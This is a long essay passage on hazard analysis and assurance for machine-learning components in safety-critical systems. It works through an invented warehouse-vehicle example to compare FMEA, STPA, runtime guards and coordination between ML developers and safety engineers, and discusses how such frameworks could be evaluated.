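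If the ML developer collects more images of people crouching and reports a separate score for them, the team might lower the occurrence and detection ratings to 3 each. Severity stays at 9 because a collision would hurt just as much, so the RPN falls to 81. The developer knows what the training data contain and the safety engineer knows what a collision does, so each would struggle to complete the first row alone.

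The RPN is a crude guide, though. A rare failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a frequent nuisance scores 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. A team should therefore look at the most severe failures whatever their RPN.

### STPA: which commands could be unsafe?

STPA has four steps. The team first lists the people the system affects and what they could lose. In the warehouse, the worst loss is an injury to a worker, and the hazard is that the vehicle moves towards a person too fast to stop. The team turns this hazard into a constraint that the vehicle must always be able to stop in time.

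The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they get. The vehicle's software commands the brakes and gets feedback from the detector. A shift supervisor restarts stopped vehicles. The ML developer updates the detector and relies on reports from the warehouse.

In the third step, the team considers how each command could be unsafe. For the command to brake, it might list these cases:

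- Missing: the vehicle does not brake for a person in its path.
- Wrong: the vehicle brakes hard for a reflection, and boxes fall on someone beside it.
- Late: the vehicle brakes when the person is already too close.
- Stopped too soon: the vehicle has stopped for a worker, who then crouches at a low shelf. The detector loses them, and the software releases the brakes.

Finally, the team works out how each case could come about. In the last case, the brakes work and the detector may be well within its permitted miss rate, but the software takes "no person detected" to mean that the person has left. The system engineer could fix this by making the vehicle wait until it has detected the person moving away.

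The supervisor's restart command can also be unsafe. If a vehicle stops for reflections thirty times a shift, the supervisor may start restarting it without looking, and eventually do so when someone is in its path. The FMEA table gave false alarms the lowest RPN because it listed their effect as delay. A good FMEA team might have thought of the supervisor, but an STPA team would have included the supervisor in its diagram from the beginning. But STPA does not estimate likelihood, so the team needs other evidence for that.

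### What ML practitioners thought in 2022

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, showed FMEA and STPA to 30 people at six companies: eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. They all worked on the social and ethical risks of ML, such as a chatbot that responds worse to people from poorer areas, so physical accidents were not their main concern. The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed.

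The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. A few said that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. Many liked that STPA begins with the people affected, and some valued it for showing how an ML system fits into a larger process. But the participants noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system, and worried that an STPA diagram could oversimplify social relationships. They also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

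One researcher said it was very hard to divide a large model into functions because the boundaries between them disappear inside it. Another participant suggested instead dividing the development process into steps such as annotation, training and evaluation.

Many participants thought their companies would be slow to adopt either method. One product manager said a company would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change its incentives to get engineers to take part. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

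Rismani and colleagues warn that these were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. No safety engineers took part either, so the interviews cannot show whether the two professions understand each other better after analysing a system together. The paper's description of FMEA seems to reverse the detection scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect. An easily caught failure would then get a higher RPN than a hidden one. The slip is small, but it shows how easily a method can change when it moves between fields.

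Researchers have since applied such methods to real ML systems. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies a system safety approach to several applications with social and ethical risks. Hong and colleagues report in their 2025 review of this research that FMEA and STPA help people find a wider range of hazards, but that most studies outside traditional safety-critical fields only discuss how teams might use hazard analysis.

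### An FMEA for the training process

The self-driving truck company Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland have published a version of FMEA for ML. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies FMEA to the process that produces a model, much as a car maker would apply it to an assembly line. It divides this process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in use, and lists possible failures and known remedies for each. For example, a team that requests data too late may train the model on images from the wrong season, so requests should specify when and where to collect the images.

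They also provide a free template with failures, causes and remedies already filled in. Teams add their own scores and name someone to carry out each action. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" prompt them to think of further problems.

Schmitt's favourite benefit, according to Torc's website, is that the method gives both teams "a shared language to understand and reduce risk". At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), he said he had often seen ML developers and safety assessors talk past each other. The shared-language benefit is the company's claim, based on his experience. He also said that the paper was conceptual and that Torc had been trying the method on a model for several months.

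One example given at the event makes the claim plausible. A safety team that finds a dangerous situation on the road may recommend better training data, but the images may be fine and the real cause may be that people systematically mislabelled them. Both teams have a better chance of finding this out if they go through the process step by step. According to the same account, severity scores come down from the analysis of the whole system, while occurrence scores go up to it, so the safety engineer and the ML developer would each supply a number that the other needs.

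The first template had some weak entries. For a team that had chosen the wrong kind of algorithm, it recommended tuning the model's settings, which cannot turn one algorithm into another. At the event two months later, Schmitt suggested better remedies, such as comparing two or three kinds of model on the same data. None of the eleven steps was devoted to labelling, which was a more serious gap. A warehouse team could have worked through every step without discussing whether to label people half hidden behind pallets.

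*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde et al., 2026) adds two steps: a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a step for producing the correct answers or rewards from which a model learns. It illustrates them with applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot, and calls the method "proven".

These applications are some evidence that teams can use the method and improve it. But the results in the paper's abstract do not measure how well ML developers and safety engineers understood each other. The paper also introduces new scoring criteria because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when applied to ML development. If two people using the same table can give the same failure a 4 and an 8 because they understand "occurrence" differently, they do not yet have a shared language.

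### Khlaaf's objection and a reply

Khlaaf argues that FMEA is the wrong kind of method for ML. Engineers developed such techniques for hardware, where parts fail at random. A manufacturer can test thousands of relays and calculate the average time between failures. But software does not wear out. A bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf calls these failures systematic, and thinks that measuring them as if they were random will not reveal the design mistakes behind them.

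The warehouse table has this problem. Its occurrence score of 5 depends on how often people crouch in front of a vehicle, as the detector's miss rate does, even though the score looks like a random failure rate.

Khlaaf also objects that FMEA concentrates on parts, so a team can overlook failures that emerge from the way parts interact, such as the vehicle that restarts in front of a crouching worker. She accepts FMEA for analysing components within a wider assessment, but thinks engineers also need methods such as STPA. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, similarly argues that engineers must consider the functional weaknesses of algorithms as well as potential failures.

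Users of the ML FMEA, which appeared after Khlaaf wrote in 2023, have a good reply to her first objection. They analyse the steps people take to build a model, so they do not need a random failure rate for the network. For example, an instruction to label only fully visible people causes a systematic failure, and the team can record that instruction in the table as a cause. The occurrence score reflects how likely such a mistake is, and the detection score how likely a reviewer is to miss it. Both scores are still judgements, but they are about work that people can inspect.

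This reply does not deal with emergent failures. An analysis of the training process does not obviously cover a supervisor who stops looking before restarting a vehicle. Schmitt's idea that a good process will produce a good model is also too optimistic. Khlaaf points out that the design of an ML model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a careful team can still end up with a detector that fails in a way nobody expected.

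The two methods could work well together. The team could use STPA to find which detector errors might hurt someone, and then use FMEA to look for development mistakes that could cause those errors. The ML FMEA already requires hazard analysis to come first, as Step Zero.

### Khlaaf's alternative

Khlaaf proposes basing the risk assessment on the operational design domain (ODD), which she extends from driving to other uses of AI. Her five categories are the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem can enter, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. The team assesses each application separately because a model that is safe for one use may be dangerous in another. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

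The team looks for hazards in the categories and their combinations. In one example, the training data for a skin cancer classifier do not properly represent some groups of patients, so the classifier may miss cancer on darker skin. The team rates the hazard's severity and likelihood, chooses mitigations and then rates it again. The mitigations become safety requirements, and the team repeats the process until all remaining risks are acceptable.

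In the warehouse, the entry for disability might lead the team to ask whether the detector recognises someone in a wheelchair, a question they might not think of while studying the average miss rate. But the baseline categories do not include clothing, so they would not directly prompt a question about the construction worker whom SMIRK often missed. They do not include lighting or weather either, although Khlaaf encourages teams to add categories and refers them to an existing scheme for driving.

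Even if a team uses only the main entries in the lists, a single application has about 6,000 combinations of people, entry points, protected characteristics and assets. Most will be irrelevant, but somebody has to decide which. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, so her ratings depend on judgement, much as FMEA scores do.

### Letting a language model write the first draft

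Hong and colleagues propose using large language models for part of hazard analysis to make it quicker. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft parts of an STPA for a simple app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested people and groups the app might affect, such as hikers and local businesses, and the researchers settled on 20. For these, they identified 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge similar hazards into 50, with a person deciding how broad each one should be.

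The researchers chose three of the 50 for further work: poor personalisation, no dashboard for monitoring the app, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They designed controls for these and looked for ways the controls could fail. This helped them realise that a dashboard achieves little if nobody checks it or if staff get tired of false alerts. In response, they added automatic alerts, a procedure for removing false ones, and a monthly check with the operator.

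However, the list also included the hazard that the app might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. A safety engineer would probably have started with that one, because a hiker could die. The researchers only wanted to illustrate their method, so their choice does not show that developers would ignore this hazard. Still, the example shows that a long list is of limited use until somebody decides which hazards matter most.

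The researchers did not try the method with developers or compare its results with an analysis by experienced safety engineers, so nobody can tell from the 1,159 hazards how many important ones are missing. Newer models might produce better lists, but a longer or more polished list could make people less likely to look for what it leaves out. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the language model and those without safety training may do a superficial analysis.

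They hope this kind of help would let safety experts concentrate on the decisions that need them and support more projects. That could help the many teams that currently do no hazard analysis. But if an ML developer completes the table alone with a language model, the developer never has to explain to a safety engineer what counts as a miss.

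## How does a shared model help people coordinate, and must there be only one?

A joint hazard analysis gets people talking, but most of a project's decisions come later, outside workshops. A shared model could help with those decisions if people consulted it whenever a problem or a change came up. They could use it to find where the problem lies, whose work depends on whose, what information nobody has agreed to pass on, and everyone affected by a change.

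### One new camera

Suppose the maker of the self-guided warehouse vehicle can no longer buy its camera. The system engineer chooses a replacement with a field of view of 100 degrees instead of 60, to cover more of the aisles to each side. The vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, and the detector has to find people at 3 metres and may miss them in at most three images in a row. These figures are invented and continue the earlier example.

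The same number of pixels now covers a wider scene, so a person 3 metres away appears about half as tall in the image. The wide lens also bends straight lines, so software has to straighten each image before the detector receives it. This raises the processing delay from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds.

In a team without a shared conceptual model, the system engineer tells the ML developer about the camera because the old training images no longer match. The developer collects new images, retrains the detector and measures the same recall as before. The safety engineer hears that the detector works as well as it used to and leaves the safety case alone. All three have done their jobs competently, but the 3-metre requirement assumed a delay of half a second. The vehicle now travels 1.6 metres before it brakes and 1.33 metres while braking, almost all of the 3 metres. If the detector also misses the person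 in three images in a row, the vehicle hits them at about 1.3 metres per second.

Now suppose the team keeps a table of what its members need from one another:

| Information | Who supplies it | Who needs it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's field of view | System engineer | ML developer, to choose training images |
| Delay before the detector's answer | System engineer | Safety engineer, to calculate the stopping distance |
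| Distance at which the detector must find people | Safety engineer | ML developer, to choose test images |
| Longest run of missed images at that distance | ML developer | Safety engineer, to check the margin |
| Top speed | System engineer | Safety engineer, for the stopping distance; warehouse manager, to plan deliveries |

The system engineer looks up what the camera affects and sends the new delay to the safety engineer, who calculates that the detector now has to find people at just over 3.5 metres. The ML developer tests the detector at that distance and finds that it misses too many people because they are so small in the image. The team can now see that the problem involves the camera, the distance and the speed, and that more training images are only one possible remedy. Limiting the vehicle to 1.7 metres per second, for instance, would let it stop within 3 metres even after three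 missed images.

The table can also show where a hand-over is missing. If the team had left the supplier of the delay blank, someone could have asked who would measure it. Teams would probably need this kind of tracing often, since the National Academies report warns that small changes to training data, model parameters or system configuration can greatly change a system's behaviour.

The table does much less than a conceptual model of ML assurance. It doesn't define risk or explain why requirements are hard to decompose. It can also mislead people if its entries are wrong or incomplete. If nobody had thought to list the delay, the system engineer might have checked the table, found nothing about stopping distances and felt reassured.

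### What research on coordination suggests

The main research on coordination did not study ML assurance, so it applies here only by analogy. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer examined the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Professional zoologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators all contributed to it for different reasons. Star and Griesemer argued that these groups could cooperate without first agreeing on their aims because they shared "boundary objects", artefacts that each group could use in its own way but that kept enough common identity to coordinate them. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

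A list of test conditions could do the same job in assurance. An ML developer can read "person crouching, 3 metres, poor light" as an instruction to collect certain images, while a safety engineer can read it as part of a claim about a hazard. Both can work from that entry without learning each other's methods. But a boundary object can also hide a disagreement, as the requirement for "varying weather conditions" may have done.

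Paul Carlile's *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), which uses early car design as its example, helps explain when a shared artefact is enough. It distinguishes differences of vocabulary, meaning and interest. If the ML developer says "latency" and the safety engineer says "response time", a glossary will help. If both say "latency", but the developer counts from when the image reaches the detector and the safety engineer from when the camera takes it, they have to discover that they mean different things. Otherwise, the 0.3 seconds of straightening could easily go uncounted.

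People can understand each other and still have different interests. Limiting the vehicle to 1.7 metres per second would solve the safety engineer's problem, but the warehouse would have a vehicle with a 15 per cent lower top speed. Retraining the detector would keep the speed but might take the ML developer a month. Carlile thought that people in this position have to change some of what they know and do, which is harder than translating. Somebody still has to give something up, but a shared calculation of how speed affects stopping distance and deliveries could help them negotiate.

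*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 studies to test whether shared understanding goes along with better teamwork. Some of the studies covered shared mental models, where team members understand their work in the same way. Others covered transactive memory, where members know different things and know who knows what.

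Together, these kinds of team cognition correlated at 0.38 with performance and 0.43 with processes such as planning and coordination. The correlation with performance corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation between teams, a small but useful share. Transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance (0.44) than shared mental models did (0.32). In the camera example, this suggests that knowing the safety engineer needs the delay would help more than understanding the stopping distance as well as the safety engineer does.

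However, an update by some of the same researchers, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), reversed this comparison. It found that knowledge held in common was more strongly related to performance, while knowledge spread among members was more strongly related to process. So a project can't use this research to decide whether to invest in a common theory or in a good list of who knows what.

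Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, analysed 107 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance. They had expected team cognition to matter more when members had different expertise, because people with similar training can understand each other without it. They found no meaningful difference, which is rather discouraging for a mixed team. Team cognition did matter more, with a correlation of 0.41, in teams that depended heavily on outsiders, which might describe an ML group that works with a separate safety department.

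These are correlations, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe shared understanding and good teamwork as influencing each other. They also distinguish between team members agreeing and being right. In the team without the table, all three people agreed that the detector was as good as before, and their agreement made the accident more likely. Ordinary performance measures might not reveal a shared mistake like this, since a team can meet every deadline for years before a rare failure hurts someone.

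### One common model or a new discipline

Fang and Johnson want one common model for safety practitioners, ML experts, regulators and anyone else involved in assurance. The best argument for this is that problems between two separate models are easy to miss. The system engineer's documents might list the delay as a property of the camera, while the safety engineer's calculation contains it as a fixed number. Neither would show that a change to one affects the other. A common model also needs fewer translations. Five groups would need ten translations if each pair made its own, but only five if each group translated its work into the common model.

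A model general enough for everyone to use may give little help with the details. The three-part model has this weakness, because one mislabelled data set can fit all three of its parts.

The National Academies committee recommends a bigger change, finding that putting ML safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" that draws on ML and systems engineering. ML researchers would have to take a broader view of systems, and safety engineers would have to embrace what is distinctive about ML. The idea is attractive because people trained in both fields would know what to ask. For example, an engineer who had trained detectors and calculated stopping distances might worry about the delay as soon as they read the new camera's data sheet.

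As an example of what such people might build, the committee's research agenda calls for public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and record how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then train a component to keep risk, in the safety engineer's sense, below a tolerable level across a range of assumptions about how common each scenario is.

But a new discipline would take years to establish, which is too long for current projects. It could also weaken verification. AMLAS calls for verifiers who are sufficiently independent of the developers, and verifiers with the same training as the developers may overlook the same things.

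### Separate models with agreed exchange points

Nikita Johnson, who helped propose the common model for ML, argued against unifying the work of safety and security engineers. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, write that no method for assuring both together has become widely adopted, mainly because real projects are too complex for such a method. Joint workshops take a lot of time and rely on everyone present being competent in the subject. Security teams are often too small to attend as many meetings as safety teams. Several major security patches can come out before one joint analysis is finished.

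The aims of safety and security engineers can also conflict. Safety engineers value openness, whereas security engineers may legitimately hide information to protect a system. A clear safety argument helps a certifier, but an attacker can also use it to find the system's weaknesses.

Johnson and Kelly therefore propose that each team keep its own experts and methods and exchange specified information with the other at agreed points in development. But they give both teams' arguments the same structure by rewriting the 4+1 principles for security, with vulnerabilities in place of hazards. They also propose common terms, limits on what the teams share, and links between records. For example, if a security engineer changes the entry for a vulnerability, the link leads to an update of any hazard that depends on it.

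The team might agree to exchange information before buying the new camera, after measuring its delay, and before releasing the retrained detector. The ML developer would not need to understand the whole safety case, nor would the safety engineer need to understand training. This arrangement suits companies where the two groups report to different managers or where a supplier builds the detector.

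There is little evidence that the framework works. The original paper only predicts its benefits. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), reports a partial evaluation with case studies, which found that the approach had "some utility" for modelling relationships between safety and security and for finding organisational gaps. This result is modest, and it concerns safety and security rather than ML.

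Machine-readable vocabularies could make the links between separate models easier to maintain. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, the diagrams that AMLAS uses for its arguments, into 468 formal statements and 58 rules that software can apply. An engineer can then search a safety case for, say, claims with no evidence or evidence added more than 180 days ago. One rule marks a claim as invalid if it rests on an invalid assumption. If the team had recorded "the detector answers within 0.5 seconds" as an assumption and later marked it invalid, the rule would also mark the claim about stopping in time as invalid.

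Someone would still have to measure the new delay and mark the assumption. The vocabulary describes the structure of an argument, so the software would not detect that two teams were using "latency" in different senses. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues designed their searches for imagined assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors, and demonstrated them on an argument about a language model's resistance to attack. They checked the vocabulary against established quality criteria, but that check does not show that teams coordinate better with it.

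### Relying less on the learned component

Perhaps the professions could also coordinate with less of a shared model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which nobody currently has for ML. They would rather design the system so that its safety depends on the learned component as little as possible. They contrast this with the "trustworthiness" perspective, where the aim is to assure the component itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions.

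Their main tool is the guard, a simple runtime monitor that also intervenes if something goes wrong. One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain region of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back, so the guard needs no ML. The safety engineer can then make a strong safety argument without knowing much about how the ML fails.

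In the warehouse, a backup proximity sensor would be a guard of this kind. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs about 1.7 metres to stop, so the sensor could trigger the brakes whenever anything was within 1.8 metres straight ahead. The sensor wouldn't need to distinguish a person from a box, and its guarantee would still hold after the camera was changed. But the vehicle would have to slow down whenever a turn left it facing a nearby rack. The sensor also couldn't prevent a collision with someone who stepped out from the side a metre ahead, though a camera might have detected them earlier.

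These limitations are much more serious for cars. A guard has to detect where other road users are, which usually requires ML. Simple emergency braking can work without ML, but it reacts abruptly and covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. A guard that uses ML can recognise more dangers, and do so earlier, but then somebody has to assure the guard's own perception.

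A second, different perception system would help, but it is hard to know by how much. Some scenes are difficult for any system, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the two systems' failures are independent.

Combining the systems' answers can also introduce new mistakes. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path.

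Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining several layers. A safety layer would use different ML perception systems to avoid most dangers, and a conventional emergency system would deal with the rest. The emergency system could have several specialised guards, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and a longer-range camera with speed control for motorways. Another component would choose the guard that suited the conditions. This seems sensible, but the component that chooses also needs assurance, and they describe the architecture without testing it on a car.

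Guards also don't remove the need to coordinate. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the main driving software has to account for the emergency system's behaviour, or it will keep triggering that system. The ML developer therefore has to know when the guard will brake, and the safety engineer has to know how often the ML will trigger it.

### Where the answers really disagree

A project could combine these approaches by guarding what it can, keeping its detailed models separate, maintaining a small common table and hiring someone trained in both fields. Supporters of the different approaches disagree mainly about how much has to be common, which depends partly on whether the professions' aims conflict. The aims of safety and security engineers can conflict over whether to publish a document. Safety engineers and ML developers both want the detector to find people, and they more often disagree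 about time, cost and which errors matter most, so the case for keeping their models separate is weaker. But they could share a model and still disagree about whether the warehouse should accept slower vehicles, so the project also needs someone with the authority to decide.

How much information is lost when evidence passes from one profession to another also matters. Exchange points work well for a delay of 0.8 seconds, because everyone interprets the number the same way once they agree when to start the clock. They work less well for an overall miss rate, which can hide a problem like the one SMIRK had with the construction worker. Johnson and Kelly similarly reject a single combined measure of safety and security risk because it would discard too much information about uncertainty.

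An ML developer could lose less information in the handover to safety engineers by passing on the missed images themselves, grouped by distance, lighting and type of person. Separate conceptual models should be enough if the team can list in advance everything the two groups need to tell each other. If important information is often something nobody thought to request, there is a much stronger case for people who know both fields.

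Whether guards are feasible depends on the application. Knowing its position is enough to guard the unmanned aircraft, but a car has to distinguish a child on the kerb from a litter bin. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems like the car need some assurance of the ML itself. For those systems, the safety engineer still has to ask the ML developer which children the detector misses.

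## How would one tell that a unifying framework works?

Safety engineers and ML developers need to exchange information about the learned component even when the system has guards, so each project has to choose a framework for that exchange. No result could contradict the claim that a framework is "useful" or "unifying", so the claim is easy to make. Anyone who wants to know whether a framework works has to decide in advance what would count as failure.

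Standards for safety-critical software have the same problem. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about testing such standards and conclude that there is no widely agreed definition of what it means for one to work. Definitions considered at the workshop included limiting the uncertainty about a system's safety, preventing particular mistakes, making developers more competent, and giving certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. A standard could do any of these without the others.

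### Six criteria that a framework could fail

A framework for ML assurance should have a place for the problems people already know about. To test this, people who did not help write the framework could collect 50 problems from incident reports and interviews, and others could try to place each one. If ten do not fit, the framework covers 80 per cent of them. A framework with a category called "other" would score 100 per cent, so the testers should also count the problems that fit only in such a category.

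People from different professions should also assign a given problem to the same part of the framework. An agreement score can measure this, as in the worked example below.

If a unifying framework works, an outsider should be able to trace hazards to data and tests, and tests to hazards. They could pick 20 hazards at random and look for the data requirements, images and test results that address each one, then pick 20 test results and work back to a hazard. Each direction reveals different gaps. For example, the outsider may find no images of people crouching for the hazard "hits someone crouching", or no hazard that a test with random noise is relevant to. The score is the share of complete chains and the time taken to follow them. A complete chain can still contain bad reasoning, as when SMIRK's overall miss rate hid its problem with the construction worker.

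The framework should still work after a change of model, data or use. Suppose a warehouse vehicle's safety case has 40 claims, and a panel of experts decides, without telling the team, that a new camera affects eight of them. The team uses the framework and flags ten claims, six of them correctly, so it misses two and reopens four unnecessarily. Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite 14 interviews with safety practitioners, who were overwhelmed by the information they had to process when analysing changes and struggled to trust and update earlier analyses. Unnecessary flags therefore matter as well as missed claims, because a framework that flagged all 40 would miss nothing but would give practitioners even more to process.

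On a real project, researchers could get some of these figures from the team's records. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a project whose stakeholders shared their safety arguments through a web tool that recorded who wrote each element and tracked versions. From records like these, researchers could work out how long a change by the system engineer took to reach a claim the safety engineer maintained.

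The framework should let each profession keep its own methods. To check this, researchers could sort a team's documents into those it would have produced anyway, those it had to rewrite, and those that exist only because of the framework. Adding two columns to the usual test report changes an ML developer's work very little. But if the developer has to learn fault tree analysis before reporting a miss rate, the framework fails this criterion, even if the safety engineer likes the result.

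Teams that use the framework should find more faults or make better decisions than teams that don't, and this test should outweigh all others. Graydon and Holloway distinguish measuring an overall effect from testing necessary conditions, which is easier but can reveal only problems, not success. A framework could be comprehensive, traceable and easy to adopt without changing any decisions. It could also score badly on agreement and still help, if arguing about where a problem belongs makes people notice something new.

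### Measuring agreement between two professions

Suppose a safety engineer and an ML developer separately sort the same 100 problems into Fang and Johnson's three categories: tests without a context (P1), a context without tests (P2), and claims not linked to the safety of the whole system (P3).

| | Developer: P1 | Developer: P2 | Developer: P3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer: P1 | 28 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
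| Safety engineer: P2 | 6 | 21 | 3 | 30 |
| Safety engineer: P3 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 28 + 21 + 21 = 70 problems, so the observed agreement is 0.70. But they would have agreed on some problems by luck. If both had assigned problems at random in the same proportions, their expected agreement would have been 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

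κ = (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people therefore reached a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. With 100 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.41 to 0.68. With 20 problems it would be about 0.24 to 0.85, so a short workshop exercise would show very little.

This result would show that the three parts mean something similar to both people. To find out whether the remaining disagreement comes from their professions, the researchers would also need scores from pairs in the same profession. If two safety engineers scored 0.57 with each other, the parts would probably be unclear to everyone. If they scored 0.85, and so did two ML developers, safety engineers and ML developers would seem to interpret the parts differently.

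A kappa of 0.55 would not show that the agreed placements are correct, or that placing a problem helps anyone solve it. Kappa also depends on how the problems are distributed. If a framework has two parts and two people each put 90 per cent of the problems into the first, chance agreement is 0.82, so agreeing on 90 per cent of the problems gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Kappa in this form also requires each problem to be assigned to exactly one part of the framework. But Lee and colleagues say that overlap between the categories in their AI safety case scheme is expected and legitimate, and Fang and Johnson's three parts overlap too. Researchers could instead ask whether a problem belongs to each part, yes or no, and calculate a separate kappa for each. Or they could ask who should act on the problem first, which is closer to what a project team needs to know.

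Even colleagues on the same study can disagree a lot about which flaws a safety case contains. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the researchers independently looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. In nine pages of one case, which argued for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one reviewer recorded 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same.

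Part of this gap arose because one reviewer stopped recording a repeated mistake after the first few instances. The same reviewer had more experience with logic and argumentation, which may explain the greater variety of fallacies on that list. But each reviewer also flagged two ambiguous passages, and none of these matched. In a safety case for storing radioactive waste, one reviewer recorded three fallacies, later reduced to two, and the other found none. Greenwell and colleagues wanted to collect fallacies, not to measure agreement, and two reviewers are far too few to generalise from. Still, a mixed team is unlikely to do better without help.

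### What researchers have tested so far

NASA commissioned the main study of whether such arguments are worth making, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017). It examined the effectiveness of assurance cases, which are like safety cases but can also cover other properties, such as security. The same team's 2015 report had already collected twelve examples of assurance cases in use and reviewed ways to evaluate them.

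*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, lists seven claims that the 2017 study drew from the literature. Two directly concern coordination. They are that assurance cases allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did and organise information more effectively than conventional methods. Four others are that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, deal with modern certification problems, offer an efficient route to certification, and are a practical way to establish due diligence. The last claim, that assurance cases succeed "where suitable", is almost impossible to disprove, because anyone could explain a failure by saying that the assurance case was unsuitable.

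The NASA study did not test these claims experimentally. According to Habli and colleagues, its results come entirely from a literature review and interviews in which people described their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic empirical research. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". This judgement carries some weight because it goes against their interests. All three work at York, which did much to develop safety cases, and Hawkins is a lead author of AMLAS.

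Other researchers have also used interviews. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, asked practitioners for their views of safety cases. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked which methods practitioners use to judge their confidence in an assurance case, and what stops them from using others. Interviews can reveal needs that an experimenter would not think of. They cannot show that a method works, because people may value a method that makes no difference to which faults they find.

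A few controlled experiments have addressed related questions. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA quantitatively. Such comparisons can help a team choose a technique, but testing whether a framework improves coordination would require comparing teams of safety engineers and ML developers that share one with similar teams that do not.

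Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment on whether the notation for a safety argument influences its structure. This matters for any trial of a shared model, because if one group got a diagram and the other got prose, the researchers could not tell whether the model or the notation had caused any difference in the results. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which works towards automatic review of assurance cases by language models, points out that assurance cases written in prose can be ambiguous and that cross-references interrupt the argument.

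We know of no controlled trial with ML teams from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The recent work is mostly demonstrations. For example, Lee and colleagues applied their templates to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Such a demonstration can show how to use the templates, but not whether a team without them would have done worse. The AMLAS case studies and Torc's work on the ML FMEA have the same limitation.

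### How the candidates compare

Most entries below are judgements based on how each approach works and on its published examples. "Not tested" means that we found no test.

| Criterion | Three-part model | AMLAS | Causal model | Joint hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known problems | Partly; no place for unforeseen hazards or for how much confidence is enough | Partly; takes the system's safety requirements as given and mainly suits supervised learning | Partly; leaves broken hardware and programming bugs to other standards | Partly; FMEA and STPA have different blind spots |
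| Professions place a problem in the same part | Not tested; one labelling error fits all three parts | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; Torc found the usual FMEA scores ambiguous for ML |
| Hazards can be traced to data and tests, and back | Not tested; asks for the links but gives no procedure | Demonstrated in SMIRK, in a simulator | Worked examples only | Worked examples only |
| Survives change | Not tested; no part for keeping an argument valid | Some support; one medical team revised its hazard analysis after deployment | Not tested; states its assumptions, which helps | Not tested |
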